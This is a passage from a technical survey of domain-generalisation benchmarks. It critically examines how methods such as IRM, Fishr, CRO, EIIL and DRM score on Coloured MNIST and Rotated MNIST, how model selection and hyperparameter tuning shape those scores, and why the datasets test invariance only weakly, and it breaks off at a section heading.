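In the original two-environment set-up, with hyperparameters tuned for IRM, Fishr scored 71.2% at test and IRM scored 65.6%. The DomainBed results are less favourable. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Ramé and colleagues report on the 0.9 environment. Their figures for ERM and IRM come from later runs than the ones above and differ slightly. V-REx penalises differences in loss between training environments, and IGA, from Koyama and Yamaguchi, penalises differences between average gradients.

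| Method | Training-domain validation | Test-domain selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 58.5 |
| V-REx | 10.2 | 55.2 |
| Fishr without moving average | 10.1 | 34.0 |
| Fishr | 10.1 | 58.9 |
| Fishr combined with IGA | 10.1 | 66.3 |

The moving average smooths Fishr's variance estimates over many training steps. Ramé and colleagues suspect this smoothing matters because DomainBed uses batches of 8 to 512 images, while the original set-up used 25,000. In a batch of 32 images from each training environment, colour disagrees with the label in about three images from one environment and six from the other, and chance can easily hide that difference.

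None of these improvements matters under training-domain validation, where all 17 methods with a published score on the 0.9 environment fall between 9.8% and 10.5%. Fishr's search ranges made it easy to select a colour-based model under this rule, because the penalty could start at any point in a 5,000-step training run, and a run in which it starts near the end is practically ERM.

ARM, which adapts to unlabelled test inputs, has the best average under training-domain validation, 56.2%, but scores only 10.2% on the 0.9 environment. Its lead comes from the 0.1 and 0.2 environments, where it scores 82.0% and 76.5%, both again above 75%. Adaptation plausibly explains this. Colour agrees with shape in 70% of images at a flip probability of 0.1 but in only 30% at 0.9, so even an unlabelled batch of test images reveals which label each colour tends to go with. ARM can learn to use this clue only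 if colour predicts opposite labels in different training environments, which it doesn't when 0.9 is the test environment. ARM therefore probably makes more use of colour than any other method.

The 0.9 environment of Coloured MNIST also strongly affects summary scores. Under test-domain selection, Fishr averages 70.8% across DomainBed's seven datasets and ERM averages 68.7%. That environment accounts for about 1.4 points of the 2.1-point difference.

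### A claimed escape from the 10% result

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, report 76.0% on the 0.9 environment under training-domain validation, with 72.1% on 0.1 and 72.4% on 0.2. Their method, Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), first trains a network in the ordinary way on the pooled training environments and freezes everything except the last layer. An adversary then alters the frozen features to construct a test distribution that is compatible with the training data under the method's causal assumptions, but on which the current classifier does badly. A learner refits the last layer to do as well as possible on the worst distribution found so far. These two steps repeat until the worst-case loss stops changing, usually after three to six rounds when 0.9 is the test environment.

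CRO's selection procedure uses no test labels. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tried 20 hyperparameter settings with three random seeds for each test environment and chose among them by accuracy on the training environments. They took the scores of 14 competing methods from published DomainBed results, and all of these scores were close to 10% on the 0.9 environment.

This is consistent with the argument that validation must prefer colour, because that argument applies only if a colour-based model is among the candidates, and CRO's score implies that none was. A model with 76% accuracy on the 0.9 environment can be right on at most 71% of the validation images, and a model with 75% on at most 75%. A single candidate that followed colour would have reached about 85% and been selected. The first phase is ordinary ERM, which would normally produce such candidates, so if its networks learned the colour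 rule, they cannot have been included in the selection. CRO's adversary removes the reliance on colour before validation, so validation chooses only among models without it.

The transplant dimension r is a hyperparameter that sets how many directions in the 128-dimensional feature space the adversary can alter, and a large enough value could have made the classifier rely on colour again. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim varied r and found an error of about 23% on the 0.9 environment for values up to 113, rising to about 90% at 128. They used small to moderate values for their main results. Choosing that range from their plot would have been a mild form of test-domain selection, since the plot shows test error. However, their theory gives an independent reason for small values. It requires the feature space to have at least (K + 2)r dimensions, where K is the number of training environments, which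 limits r to 32 here.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim believe that the final classifier relies on shape, but their plot of training checkpoints raises a doubt about this. Many checkpoints had a risk of 0.35 to 0.42 on the training environments and 0.22 to 0.30 on the 0.9 environment. If these are error rates, as the reported accuracies suggest, the models were more accurate in the test environment than in the training environments, which would not happen if they ignored colour. At the midpoints of these ranges, a model would be right on about 59% of the digits whose colour matches their label and 76% of the others, so it would be using colour in reverse.

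The selected model is not necessarily one of these checkpoints. Its accuracy of 76.0% ± 0.7 is compatible with the 75% limit. A version of Fishr that applied its penalty only to the feature extractor showed a similar pattern in the original set-up, with 65.6% accuracy in training and 73.8% at test.

Even if CRO did learn to use shape alone, ERM's validation accuracy would be at least ten points higher. A user would therefore choose CRO only if they already believed that the link between colour and label could reverse.

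## Whether solving Coloured MNIST shows that a method finds invariance

The usual reading of a good score on Coloured MNIST is an argument in three steps:

1. The method scores close to 75% in the 0.9 environment.
2. Only a predictor that uses shape and ignores colour gets such a score.
3. The method can therefore tell an invariant feature from a spurious one.

All three steps are open to doubt, because the score may depend on tuning with test labels, a model can reach 75% while still using colour, and a method can produce a model that doesn't use colour for reasons that have little to do with invariance.

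### What an accuracy of 75% rules out

Test accuracy alone is weak evidence that a method finds invariance. At a colour-flip probability of 0.9, a predictor can score 75% without using shape if it chooses the opposite of the label that colour suggests on five images in eight and guesses at random on the rest. (This figure, like others below that no source reports, is calculated from the benchmark's construction.) The same predictor would score only 25% and 31% in the training environments, so checking training accuracy would distinguish it from one that uses shape.

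Accuracies of 75% at colour-flip rates of both 0.1 and 0.9 show that a model predicts labels from shape, because only a predictor that follows shape on every image reaches both. But a model can predict every label from shape while its confidence still varies with colour, and accuracy doesn't measure confidence. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that IRMv1 can prefer such a model.

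### Coloured MNIST as two bits

Kamath and colleagues replace each image with two numbers, a shape bit x1 and a colour bit x2. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape bit equals y except with probability α, the label noise. The colour bit equals y except with probability β_e, the colour-flip probability of environment e. The model leaves out the difficulty of recognising the digits.

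Take a predictor f = a·x1 + b·x2, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. Write r = 1 − 2α and c_e = 1 − 2β_e. Then x1·y averages r, x2·y averages c_e, and x1·x2 averages r·c_e. The IRMv1 penalty is the square of the gradient

G_e = E[(f − y)·f] = a² + b² + 2abr·c_e − ar − b·c_e

For the penalty to vanish in two environments, G_e must be zero in both. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

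b(2ar − 1)(c_1 − c_2) = 0

The flip probabilities differ, so either b = 0 or a = 1/(2r). If b = 0, the gradient is a² − ar, and a must be 0 or r. If a = 1/(2r), the terms containing c_e cancel and the rest give

b² = 1/2 − 1/(4r²)

This has a real, non-zero solution only if r² is greater than 1/2, which means the label noise must be below about 14.6% (or above 85.4%, where shape predicts the opposite label). Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM.

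**At 25% noise**, the level in the original benchmark, IRMv1 with a large λ selects the right predictor in theory. Here r is 0.5 and b² would have to be −0.5, so only two predictors of this form have zero penalty: 0.5·x1, which uses only shape, and the one that always outputs zero. IRMv1 selects the shape predictor because its loss is lower, 0.375 against 0.5. Predictors of a more general form can use colour and still have zero penalty, but their training loss is higher. ERM learns roughly 0.29·x1 + 0.60·x2, and its loss in the 0.9 environment is 0.985, almost twice that of always outputting zero.

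**At 10% noise**, r is 0.8, and a second kind of solution appears with a = 0.625 and b = ±0.33. Both predictors use colour, but the gradient is zero for any value of c_e, so their penalty is zero in every environment. Kamath and colleagues trained on flip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25 and tested on 0.9. The table gives the losses in their example.

| Predictor | a | b | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0.25 | Loss at 0.9 | Accuracy in all three |
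|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 90% |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 90% |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 90% |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM at 0.9, but the predictor they list works out to 0.30.)

IRMv1 selects the coloured solution over shape alone because both have zero penalty and the coloured one has the lower training loss. The coloured solution's test loss is about double that of the shape predictor, and higher than ERM's. Increasing λ raises b smoothly from 0.25 to 0.33, which makes the test loss worse. More training environments don't help unless their average flip probability is above about 0.29.

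Accuracy doesn't show any of this, because all three predictors take their sign from shape and so are right on the same 90% of digits. The same holds at every other noise level, because colour could outweigh shape in the IRMv1 solution only if r were greater than 1. Someone who reported only accuracy would conclude that both IRMv1 and ERM had solved the 10% version.

The 25% noise in Coloured MNIST thus makes ERM fail, because colour becomes the better predictor, but it helps IRMv1 by removing the false solutions of its penalty. With 10% noise and the original flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the solution that uses colour would have a training loss of about 0.13, compared with 0.18 for the one that uses only shape.

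Arjovsky and colleagues used cross-entropy, for which the false solutions appear only when label noise is below about 7.7%. In Kamath and colleagues' example, with 5% noise and flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the IRMv1 solution is 99% confident when colour agrees with shape and 71% confident when it disagrees. In an environment with a flip probability of 0.9, it would be right about 68% of the time when they agree and 99% when they disagree. Its cross-entropy there would be 0.52, compared with 0.20 for shape alone.

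### Do real networks fail in the same way?

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits, using squared loss and 100 random choices of hyperparameters for each method. On the original problem, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the 10% version, the two did about equally well. The two-bit model predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ERM there, but the theory describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. The predicted failure was easier to see in a network that processed shape and colour separately, particularly when colour was the invariant feature and shape the spurious one. It was generally harder to see with cross-entropy.

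Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the quantities that the IRMv1 penalty compares. For squared loss, full IRM requires the average label at each output value to equal that value, so the relation between output and label must be the same in every environment. IRMv1 only requires E[f·y] = E[f²] within each environment, and both sides can differ between environments. In the 10% example, both are 0.70 at a flip probability of 0.2 and 0.67 at 0.25.

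Their alternative, MRI-v1, requires E[f·y] to be the same in every environment. In the two-bit model this average is ar + b·c_e, so the condition holds only if b = 0, whatever the noise level. This result assumes that r is the same in every environment. If label noise also differed between the training environments, a predictor could use colour to cancel the difference and still satisfy the condition.

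### How the original score depends on tuning

The original IRM experiment used the test environment to choose its settings, according to Kamath and colleagues. Arjovsky and colleagues tried random hyperparameters for IRMv1 and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. They chose ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily. The criterion used for IRMv1 favours networks that classify by shape, which is the behaviour the experiment was meant to demonstrate. The comparison therefore favours IRMv1, though ERM would still have done poorly if tuned on the test environment, since it reached only 30% accuracy when DomainBed allowed such tuning.

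In every trial, λ was 1 for the first 50 to 250 of 501 training steps and then jumped to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. Once λ exceeds about 62, the correct solution, which uses shape, has the better objective value. Every trial passed that threshold, so the difficulty was in finding the correct solution during training.

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation, reports accuracy above 70% in training and above 60% at test, but only after "trying lots of hyperparameters and various tricks", and the results varied by random seed. In the most common failure, the penalty was too strong relative to the training loss, so the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy.

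The two-bit model suggests why. The always-zero predictor and the shape predictor both have zero penalty, but the predictors between them do not. With squared loss and the original noise and flip probabilities, a model that starts near zero gets stuck there once λ exceeds a few hundred, because moving away raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss. Keeping λ at 1 for the first part of training lets the network move away from zero before λ increases, so the schedule is an essential part of the method.

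A very large λ causes a different problem with finite data. In a random sample, the link between shape and label is never exactly equal in two environments. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the label noise in three environments from 25% to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes to the colour flips. The only predictor with a penalty of exactly zero was then the one that always outputs zero. Bae and colleagues tested this on images, with label noise that differed between the two training environments by up to five percentage points. The test accuracy of IRMv1 fell as the difference grew.

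Network size matters too. Lin (2022) argues in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM turns into ERM when a network overfits, and reports that a slightly larger model or less training data makes IRM methods much worse. If a network fits every training label perfectly, its loss and gradient are close to zero in each environment, whichever features it used. This may explain why the penalty stayed near zero when Bae and colleagues halved the training data, even though test accuracy fell. The network in the original search had only 64 to 511 units per hidden layer.

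An obvious way to select a model without test labels is to pick the one with the lowest training objective. Kamath and colleagues tried this on the original problem, using the IRMv1 objective at λ = 1,000,000. The selected network had a notably higher test loss than always answering zero. So the low penalty that defines the method was not a reliable sign of success even at 25% noise, where in theory it should be.

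### Small changes to the problem

If IRMv1 had learned to detect invariance, small changes to the dataset shouldn't matter much. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, used five or ten classes, with one colour for each. Bae and colleagues quote the results, in per cent:

| Model | 5 classes, training | 5 classes, test | 10 classes, training | 10 classes, test |
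|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2 | 41.0 | 92.6 | 39.2 |
| IRMv1 | 82.2 | 62.0 | 83.4 | 58.6 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.2 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 71.9 |

IRMv1 still beats ERM by about 20 points. But its training accuracy is well above 75%, the most a classifier can reach using shape alone, so it must be using colour.

Bae and colleagues then added a second spurious feature to the two-class version, a small patch in one of two opposite corners of the image. The colour and patch flip probabilities were 0.1 and 0.2 in one training environment and 0.2 and 0.1 in the other. When both probabilities were 0.9 at test time, IRMv1 scored 13.4%. Bae and colleagues present this as a failure of IRMv1, which has no guarantee when there are as many spurious features as environments.

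Instead, IRMv1 probably found an invariant predictor other than the intended one. Suppose a model only counts how many of the two features point to label 1. In each training environment, the label is 1 with probability 97% if both do and 50% if they disagree. The count has the same relation to the label in both environments, so it is an invariant feature by definition, and full IRM would accept it too. A model that follows the count, and uses shape only to break ties, would score 94.5%, 88% and 14.5% when both flip probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. IRMv1's measured scores were close to these, at 93.5%, 86.4% and 13.4%.

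Bae and colleagues' own method, meta-IRM, scored 54.5% at test and only 58.1% and 56.8% at flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, so it avoided the spurious features but learned little from shape.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports another failure, from running the original IRM code on coloured digits with two labels and two colours per label. In one version, four environments each had a fixed colour for each label. In the other, two environments mixed each label's colours in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM in either version, while a model trained on grey images "worked perfectly". This result counts against IRM only if the two labels shared colours. If each label had its own pair, colour would identify the label with certainty in every training environment, and comparing environments could not show that colour was a spurious cue.

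### Methods that do without environment labels

Some methods score well on Coloured MNIST without knowing which environment an image came from. This seems to be stronger evidence that they detect invariance, because they use less information. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposes EIIL, which first divides the pooled training data into the environments that violate the invariance condition most strongly, and then runs an invariant learning method such as IRM on them. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) explains that the experiments use two environments and that the search adjusts each training example's probability of belonging to one of them.

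In the two-bit model, such a search could start from an ERM classifier and try to maximise its IRMv1 penalty. At 25% label noise, ERM relies mainly on colour, so examples whose colour matches the label have a negative gradient and the others a positive one. The penalty is therefore largest when these two groups are in separate environments. The colour-flip probability is then 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, while shape matches the label 75% of the time in both. This difference in colour-flip probability is ten times as large as in the original environments, so IRM can easily detect it.

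*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) combined EIIL with IRM and found that inferred environments could improve on the hand-made ones. Inferring environments also made invariant learning possible with data from only one original environment.

With 10% label noise and the same flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, ERM relies mainly on shape, and the same search would separate examples by whether their shape matches the label. Shape would then look spurious, and colour, which matches the label 85% of the time in both groups, would look invariant. IRM would discard shape, follow colour and score 10% at test, compared with 90% for ERM. On this analysis, EIIL detects whichever feature ERM relies on, and it succeeds on Coloured MNIST because that feature is colour, the spurious one.

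*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates between the two stages instead. It redraws the environments using the current invariant model's information about which features are invariant. This could correct a bad first division, but it could also reinforce one if the model had started to follow colour.

### Using the order of the data

Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, uses a different clue, the order in which the data arrived. His method, DRM, trains a network so that its internal features seem to come from one unchanging source. For the Coloured MNIST experiment, it works as follows:

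1. The network encodes a sequence of training images in their original order.
2. For each image, a detector measures the distance from its encoding to the nearest other encoding seen so far with the same label.
3. The detector ranks this distance against those of the other images with that label. If nothing has changed over time, every rank is equally likely.
4. A running score grows when the ranks depart from this pattern, like the winnings of a gambler who bets against it.
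5. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the average score.

Majumdar's Coloured MNIST has 25% label noise and a colour-flip probability of 0.1 in the first half of the data and 0.4 in the second. DRM needs the link between colour and label to change visibly during training, but it doesn't need colour to be the better predictor, since colour and shape each match the label 75% of the time in the pooled data. The change in flip probability is three times as large as the gap between the original training environments. Ignoring colour doesn't lower training accuracy here, whereas in the original it lowers it by ten percentage points. Majumdar reports that DRM performs about as well as an IRM model given the point where the change occurs.

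He also built a version with two numerical features that is closer to the original in this respect. The spurious feature's flip probability rises gradually from 0 to 0.3, so the feature is right 85% of the time on average. The paper describes DRM as nearly matching an oracle's 75% test accuracy, but in the paper's hyperparameter sweep DRM averages 63% over five seeds at the settings listed for this experiment, and between 51% and 72% across all settings. If the sweep is representative, the result is less reliable than the description suggests.

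DRM matches the features given the label, so it shares a weakness with conditional domain adaptation. If the mix of digits within a label changed over time, the detector would react to shape as well. Majumdar acknowledges that DRM is the wrong tool for problems where an invariant prediction rule exists but no representation removes the shift. He also expects it to fail if the training data don't vary as the test data do, or if the detector is too weak to pick up the change.

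### Is the benchmark a necessary test?

Defenders of Coloured MNIST can reply that these objections expect too much of it. Like a software unit test, it checks one simple behaviour, so a method that passes may still have faults. But a method that can't ignore colour in such a simple dataset is unlikely to ignore a subtler spurious feature. On this view, passing is necessary for finding invariance, and nobody should have treated it as sufficient.

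The reply is right about sufficiency, and Coloured MNIST cannot detect some faults at all. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data and ERM on the rest. Its penalty is tiny, but it behaves like ERM in test environments whose features lie far from those seen in training. Coloured MNIST could not expose such a predictor, because its test digits have the same shapes and colours as its training digits.

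Finding an invariant feature also doesn't guarantee a low worst-case error. Kamath and colleagues describe a problem with two features, each of which is invariant on its own. The first is equally informative in every environment and gives a loss of 0.47. The second is more often informative than the first in the training environments, so even full IRM selects it, but in other environments it is almost always zero and carries almost no information about the label. Its loss there approaches 0.5, the loss of a predictor that always outputs zero. Coloured MNIST doesn't test a method's choice between invariant features, because it contains only one useful one.

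Coloured MNIST is a necessary test only for a complete procedure, with its optimiser, schedule and selection rule fixed before anyone looks at the test environment. Full IRM solves the two-bit problem exactly, and any two different flip probabilities are enough for it to identify shape. Yet networks trained with IRMv1 score from 10% to 67% on the images, depending on the penalty schedule, network size and selection rule. A low score can therefore reflect a fault in any of these and doesn't refute the principle behind the method.

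## Rotated MNIST and shifts that leave the labelling rule alone

Rotated MNIST tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar inputs. Its test digits are rotated by an angle that is missing from the training data, but shape determines the label in the same way at every angle. It has no cue that helps in training and misleads at test, which is what makes ERM fail on Coloured MNIST. Nearly every method now gets about 98% on Rotated MNIST.

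### Two versions of the dataset

Ghifary and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from MNIST's training set, 100 of each digit, and shrank them to 16 × 16 pixels to save computation. They kept the original set unrotated and made five copies, rotated counterclockwise by 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. Each of the six angles is an environment. A model trains on five of them, or 5,000 images, and is tested on the sixth.

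Having the same digits at every angle suited the proposed method, a multi-task autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder compresses an image into features and rebuilds the image from them. The multi-task version uses one encoder for all the training angles and a separate decoder for each, so from a digit at 15 degrees it must rebuild the same digit at the other angles as well as the original. Five training angles give 25 tasks, one for each pairing of an input angle with an output angle. Features that do well on all of them should describe the digit more than its angle, and a classifier then learns from those features.

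DomainBed divides all 70,000 MNIST digits evenly among the six angles instead, so no digit appears in both training and test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* objects to the original version because reusing the digits leaks test data into training, and because limiting the training data to so few digits makes the task harder in an unrealistic way. The leak should raise scores and the shortage of data should lower them, so it isn't obvious which version is easier. The difference in size is large. DomainBed trains on about 46,700 different digits, 47 times as many as the original. (This figure, like others below that no source reports, is calculated from the published constructions and tables.)

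### What rotation isolates

In the original version every angle has the same number of each digit, so the angle carries no information about the label. The best classifier for the pooled training data therefore relies on shape, which also works at test time. With the angle as the feature, the measures from *OoD-Bench* give a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0, compared with 0 and 0.75 for Coloured MNIST.

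The real diversity shift is probably somewhat smaller than 1. Ghifary and colleagues note that the unrotated digits are not all exactly upright, so a slanted digit 1 from one environment can look like a straighter one from the next.

Rotated MNIST has no flipped labels, so the highest possible accuracy is close to 100%, compared with 75% on Coloured MNIST. Choosing hyperparameters is also much easier, because the model that recognises shapes best tends to score highest on both validation and test data. ERM averages 98.0% with either training-domain validation or leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, and 98.1% with test-domain selection. On Coloured MNIST, the choice of selection method changed ERM's average by 24 points.

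IRM has little to correct here. A network could learn a separate way of recognising digits at each of the five training angles and classify every training digit correctly. The IRMv1 penalty would then be close to zero, yet the network might still fail at the sixth angle.

### Between and beyond the training angles

Of the six test angles, 0 and 75 degrees are harder than the rest. The model has to extrapolate to them because all the training angles lie on one side, whereas it can interpolate to 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees from training angles on both sides. The nearest training angle is 15 degrees away in all six tests, so that distance cannot explain the difference in difficulty.

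Results from very different methods show the effect. *DIVA* (Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019) learns separate features for the angle, the digit and everything else, and classifies using only the digit features. Ilse and colleagues point out that this structure matches how the rotated dataset is made. MetaVIB, from *Learning to Learn with Variational Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020), repeatedly sets aside one training angle to simulate an unseen one, and pulls the features of digits at that angle towards those of the same digits at the other angles. The table gives accuracy in per cent by test angle. The first four rows use the 1,000-digit version, and the last uses DomainBed's version with training-domain validation.

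| Method | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on raw pixels | 52.4 | 74.1 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 55.4 | 63.7 |
| Multi-task autoencoder (denoising version) | 82.5 | 96.3 | 93.4 | 78.6 | 94.2 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| DIVA | 93.5 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 93.0 | 97.2 |
| MetaVIB | 91.3 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 92.8 | 97.1 |
| ERM in DomainBed | 95.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 98.0 |

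DIVA makes nearly nine times as many errors at the end angles as at the middle ones, and DomainBed's ERM makes about four times as many. Ghifary and colleagues found a similar pattern when they shrank the digits instead of rotating them. Their denoising autoencoder scored 98.0% on digits at 0.9 of full size after training on both larger and smaller digits, but 76.0% on full-size digits after training only on smaller ones.

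Adding unlabelled digits at the training angles didn't improve extrapolation much. Ilse and colleagues used up to nine times as many unlabelled images as labelled ones, and DIVA's accuracy at 0 degrees stayed between 93.0% and 93.9%.

The low scores at 45 degrees in the first two rows don't fit the pattern. All seven methods that Ghifary and colleagues tested did worse there than at 30 or 60 degrees, although 45 degrees also has training angles on both sides. The dip may come from the original images or the way they were processed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which collected figures from earlier papers, lists a score of 85.2% at 45 degrees for MMD-AAE, a later autoencoder method, but Du and colleagues reported 98.2%. At 15 degrees the two scores were much closer, 96.9% and 98.6%.

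The middle angles also give some evidence of the leak. MetaVIB, trained on only 1,000 different digits, scores 99.9% at 15 degrees, or about one error per 1,000 images. DomainBed's ERM, trained on 47 times as many digits, makes about ten errors per 1,000. At the end angles, ERM is about four points ahead. A plausible reason is that, in the original version, a test digit at 15 degrees has labelled copies of itself at 0 and 30 degrees in the training data, so a network can do well by recognising that digit. At an end angle, it has copies on only one side. But the networks and training methods also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

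Even without the leak, a network could reach 99% accuracy at a middle angle without having learned to ignore rotation. A digit at 30 degrees looks a lot like the same digit at 15 or 45 degrees, so tolerating small changes could be enough. The end angles are a better test, but they extend the range by only 15 degrees and give little evidence of what would happen at 120.

### Why the average no longer separates methods

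*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* presents its ERM result of 98.0% as better than all earlier published results, the best of which was DIVA's 97.2%. The two results used different versions of the dataset, so they are not directly comparable, and the paper lists the larger training set among the likely reasons for ERM's higher score. ERM's advantage comes entirely from the end angles, since it is slightly behind DIVA at the four middle ones.

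The methods are almost tied within DomainBed, where the comparisons are fairer. The nine averages lie between 97.9% and 98.1% under training-domain validation, and between 97.8% and 98.2% under test-domain selection. No standard error is above 0.1 points. DomainBed evaluates on about 56,000 images across the six angles, so a difference of 0.1 points in the average amounts to 56 images. If nine methods were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.05 points, the expected spread from chance alone would be about 0.15 points, so these averages give almost no basis for ranking the methods.

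Averaging across angles also hides the remaining differences between methods. Under training-domain validation, all nine methods score between 98.8% and 99.1% at every middle angle, and these angles make up two thirds of the average. Scores at the end angles vary more, from 95.6% to 96.6% at 0 degrees and from 95.5% to 96.9% at 75 degrees.

Some of this variation may be real. At 75 degrees, IRM scores 95.5 ± 0.3 and ERM scores 96.7 ± 0.2. IRM also trails under the other two selection rules, by 1.1 and 0.2 points. The 1.2-point deficit lowers IRM's average by only 0.2 points. Other differences look like noise. At 0 degrees, MMD, a method that makes the distribution of features similar across environments, beats ERM by one point under training-domain validation but trails it by 0.3 points under test-domain selection.

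Newer methods have not changed the picture. Chen and colleagues report test-domain selection results for CMA, their method for matching the first and second derivatives of the loss across environments:

| Method | Rotated MNIST | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.8 ± 0.1 | 54.5 ± 0.2 |
| CORAL | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 55.7 ± 0.5 |
| Fishr | 97.9 ± 0.0 | 62.0 ± 1.7 |
| CMA | 97.9 ± 0.1 | 62.5 ± 0.9 |

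CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features. The four methods' scores span 8 points on Coloured MNIST but only 0.2 on Rotated MNIST. Including Rotated MNIST in an average over several datasets therefore adds nearly the same number to every method's total and makes the differences between methods look smaller.

The exact maximum accuracy on Rotated MNIST is unknown. The dataset's construction doesn't imply a limit like the 75% for Coloured MNIST, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* doesn't say how to establish one. The remaining 1% error rate at the middle angles could come from illegible digits or from the rotation.

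### Solving the task with prior knowledge

A researcher who knows that the digits will be rotated can recreate the test environment by adding rotated copies to the training data. For example, rotating a 60-degree training image by another 15 degrees produces a 75-degree image. The test would then measure ordinary generalisation to new digits. For this reason DomainBed rules out rotated copies, and it uses no data augmentation on its two MNIST datasets. It allows random crops, flips and colour changes on its photographic datasets, where nobody knows in advance exactly what will differ.

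Building the knowledge into the network has a similar effect. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this on an older dataset from 2007, also called rotated MNIST, which has no held-out angle. An ordinary convolutional network scored 94.7%. Averaging a network's outputs over four copies of each image, a quarter turn apart, raised this to 97.3% and cut the errors almost in half. Turning each image to a standard orientation before classifying it gave 95.5% or 96.5%, depending on whether the network that chose the orientation was trained.

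A network that gives the same output after every quarter turn would never have to extrapolate on the six-angle benchmark, even though no two of the benchmark's angles differ by 90 degrees. Its output is the same at 0 degrees and 90 degrees, so a test angle of 75 degrees lies between training angles at 60 and, in effect, 90. A test angle of 0 lies between 15 and −15, which is equivalent to 75. This works because the six angles are evenly spaced around a quarter turn.

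The ban on adding rotated copies of the training images is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a general method can learn about rotation from examples. It is a poor guide to practice, because someone who expected tilted images would simply add those copies. The ban also does not exclude all prior knowledge. DomainBed's own network for the MNIST datasets applies the same filters across the whole image and averages the results over all positions, which builds in the assumption that a digit's position matters little. This assumption is allowed because the environments differ in rotation rather than position.

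*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also asks whether any features that identify a digit are unaffected by rotation. The obvious hard case is 6 and 9, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. If only their orientation distinguished the two, a fully rotation-invariant classifier would have to guess between them on about a fifth of all digits, which would limit its accuracy to about 90%.

The averaged network from Sverdlov and colleagues gives the same output for an image and its upside-down copy, yet it scored 97.3%. It must therefore distinguish most 6s from most 9s by something other than orientation, perhaps the shape of the tail.

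The six-angle benchmark doesn't require full rotation invariance. Its 6s are turned by 0 to 75 degrees, while its 9s look like 6s turned by 180 to 255 degrees. The two ranges are at least 105 degrees apart, so a network can tell the two digits apart by orientation and still score 100%.

### What the dataset can still test

Methods have the most room for improvement at the end angles, 0 and 75 degrees. Every method in DomainBed misclassifies more than 3% of the digits there, compared with about 1% at the middle angles. Reporting the end angles separately would show a method's effect on extrapolation without averaging in the four nearly identical scores from the middle angles.

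Wider gaps between the training angles would make interpolation harder too. For example, with training data at only 0 and 75 degrees, a test digit at 30 or 45 degrees would be 30 degrees from the nearest training angle. A recent dataset spaces its environments 45 degrees apart, but it also varies colour, so its scores don't measure the effect of rotation alone.

Small samples also separate methods better. On the 1,000-digit version, the six methods that Du and colleagues compared had average scores between 94.9% and 97.1%, and scores at 0 degrees between 85.7% and 91.3%. Neither their comparison nor that of Ilse and colleagues includes plain ERM, so neither shows how much these methods gain over ordinary training. Scores from different papers are also hard to combine, since MMD-AAE's score at 75 degrees was 81.2% in the earlier figures and 88.9% in those of Du and colleagues. A better version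 would use about 1,000 digits per angle, with different digits at each angle, and include a carefully tuned ERM baseline.

Finally, Rotated MNIST can reveal methods that **make ERM worse**. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) train a second network to guess the environment from the features, while the main network learns features that prevent this. That should do no harm here, because the angle says nothing about the label. DANN does average 97.9% under both training-domain validation and test-domain selection, but under leave-one-domain-out cross-validation its average falls to 89.1 ± 5.5. (The separate scores for each angle in the same paper average 91.7%, which is still far below ERM's 98.0%.)

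At 15 degrees, a middle angle, DANN scored 78.1 ± 16.5% under this rule. With three repeats, a standard error that large means at least one run scored below 50%. Adversarial training is a more likely cause than feature matching itself, since MMD and CORAL also match features and both averaged 98.1% under the same rule. Adversarial training depends on a balance between two competing networks, and settings that worked with four training angles may fail when DomainBed retrains the model on all five.

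## Versions of the digit datasets that change one design choice

Researchers have made versions of Coloured MNIST that change the link between colour and label, use a different cue, add a second kind of shift or change the prediction target. Ideally each version would change only one design choice, but most change several, which limits what researchers can learn from comparing them with the original.

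### How colour becomes linked to the label

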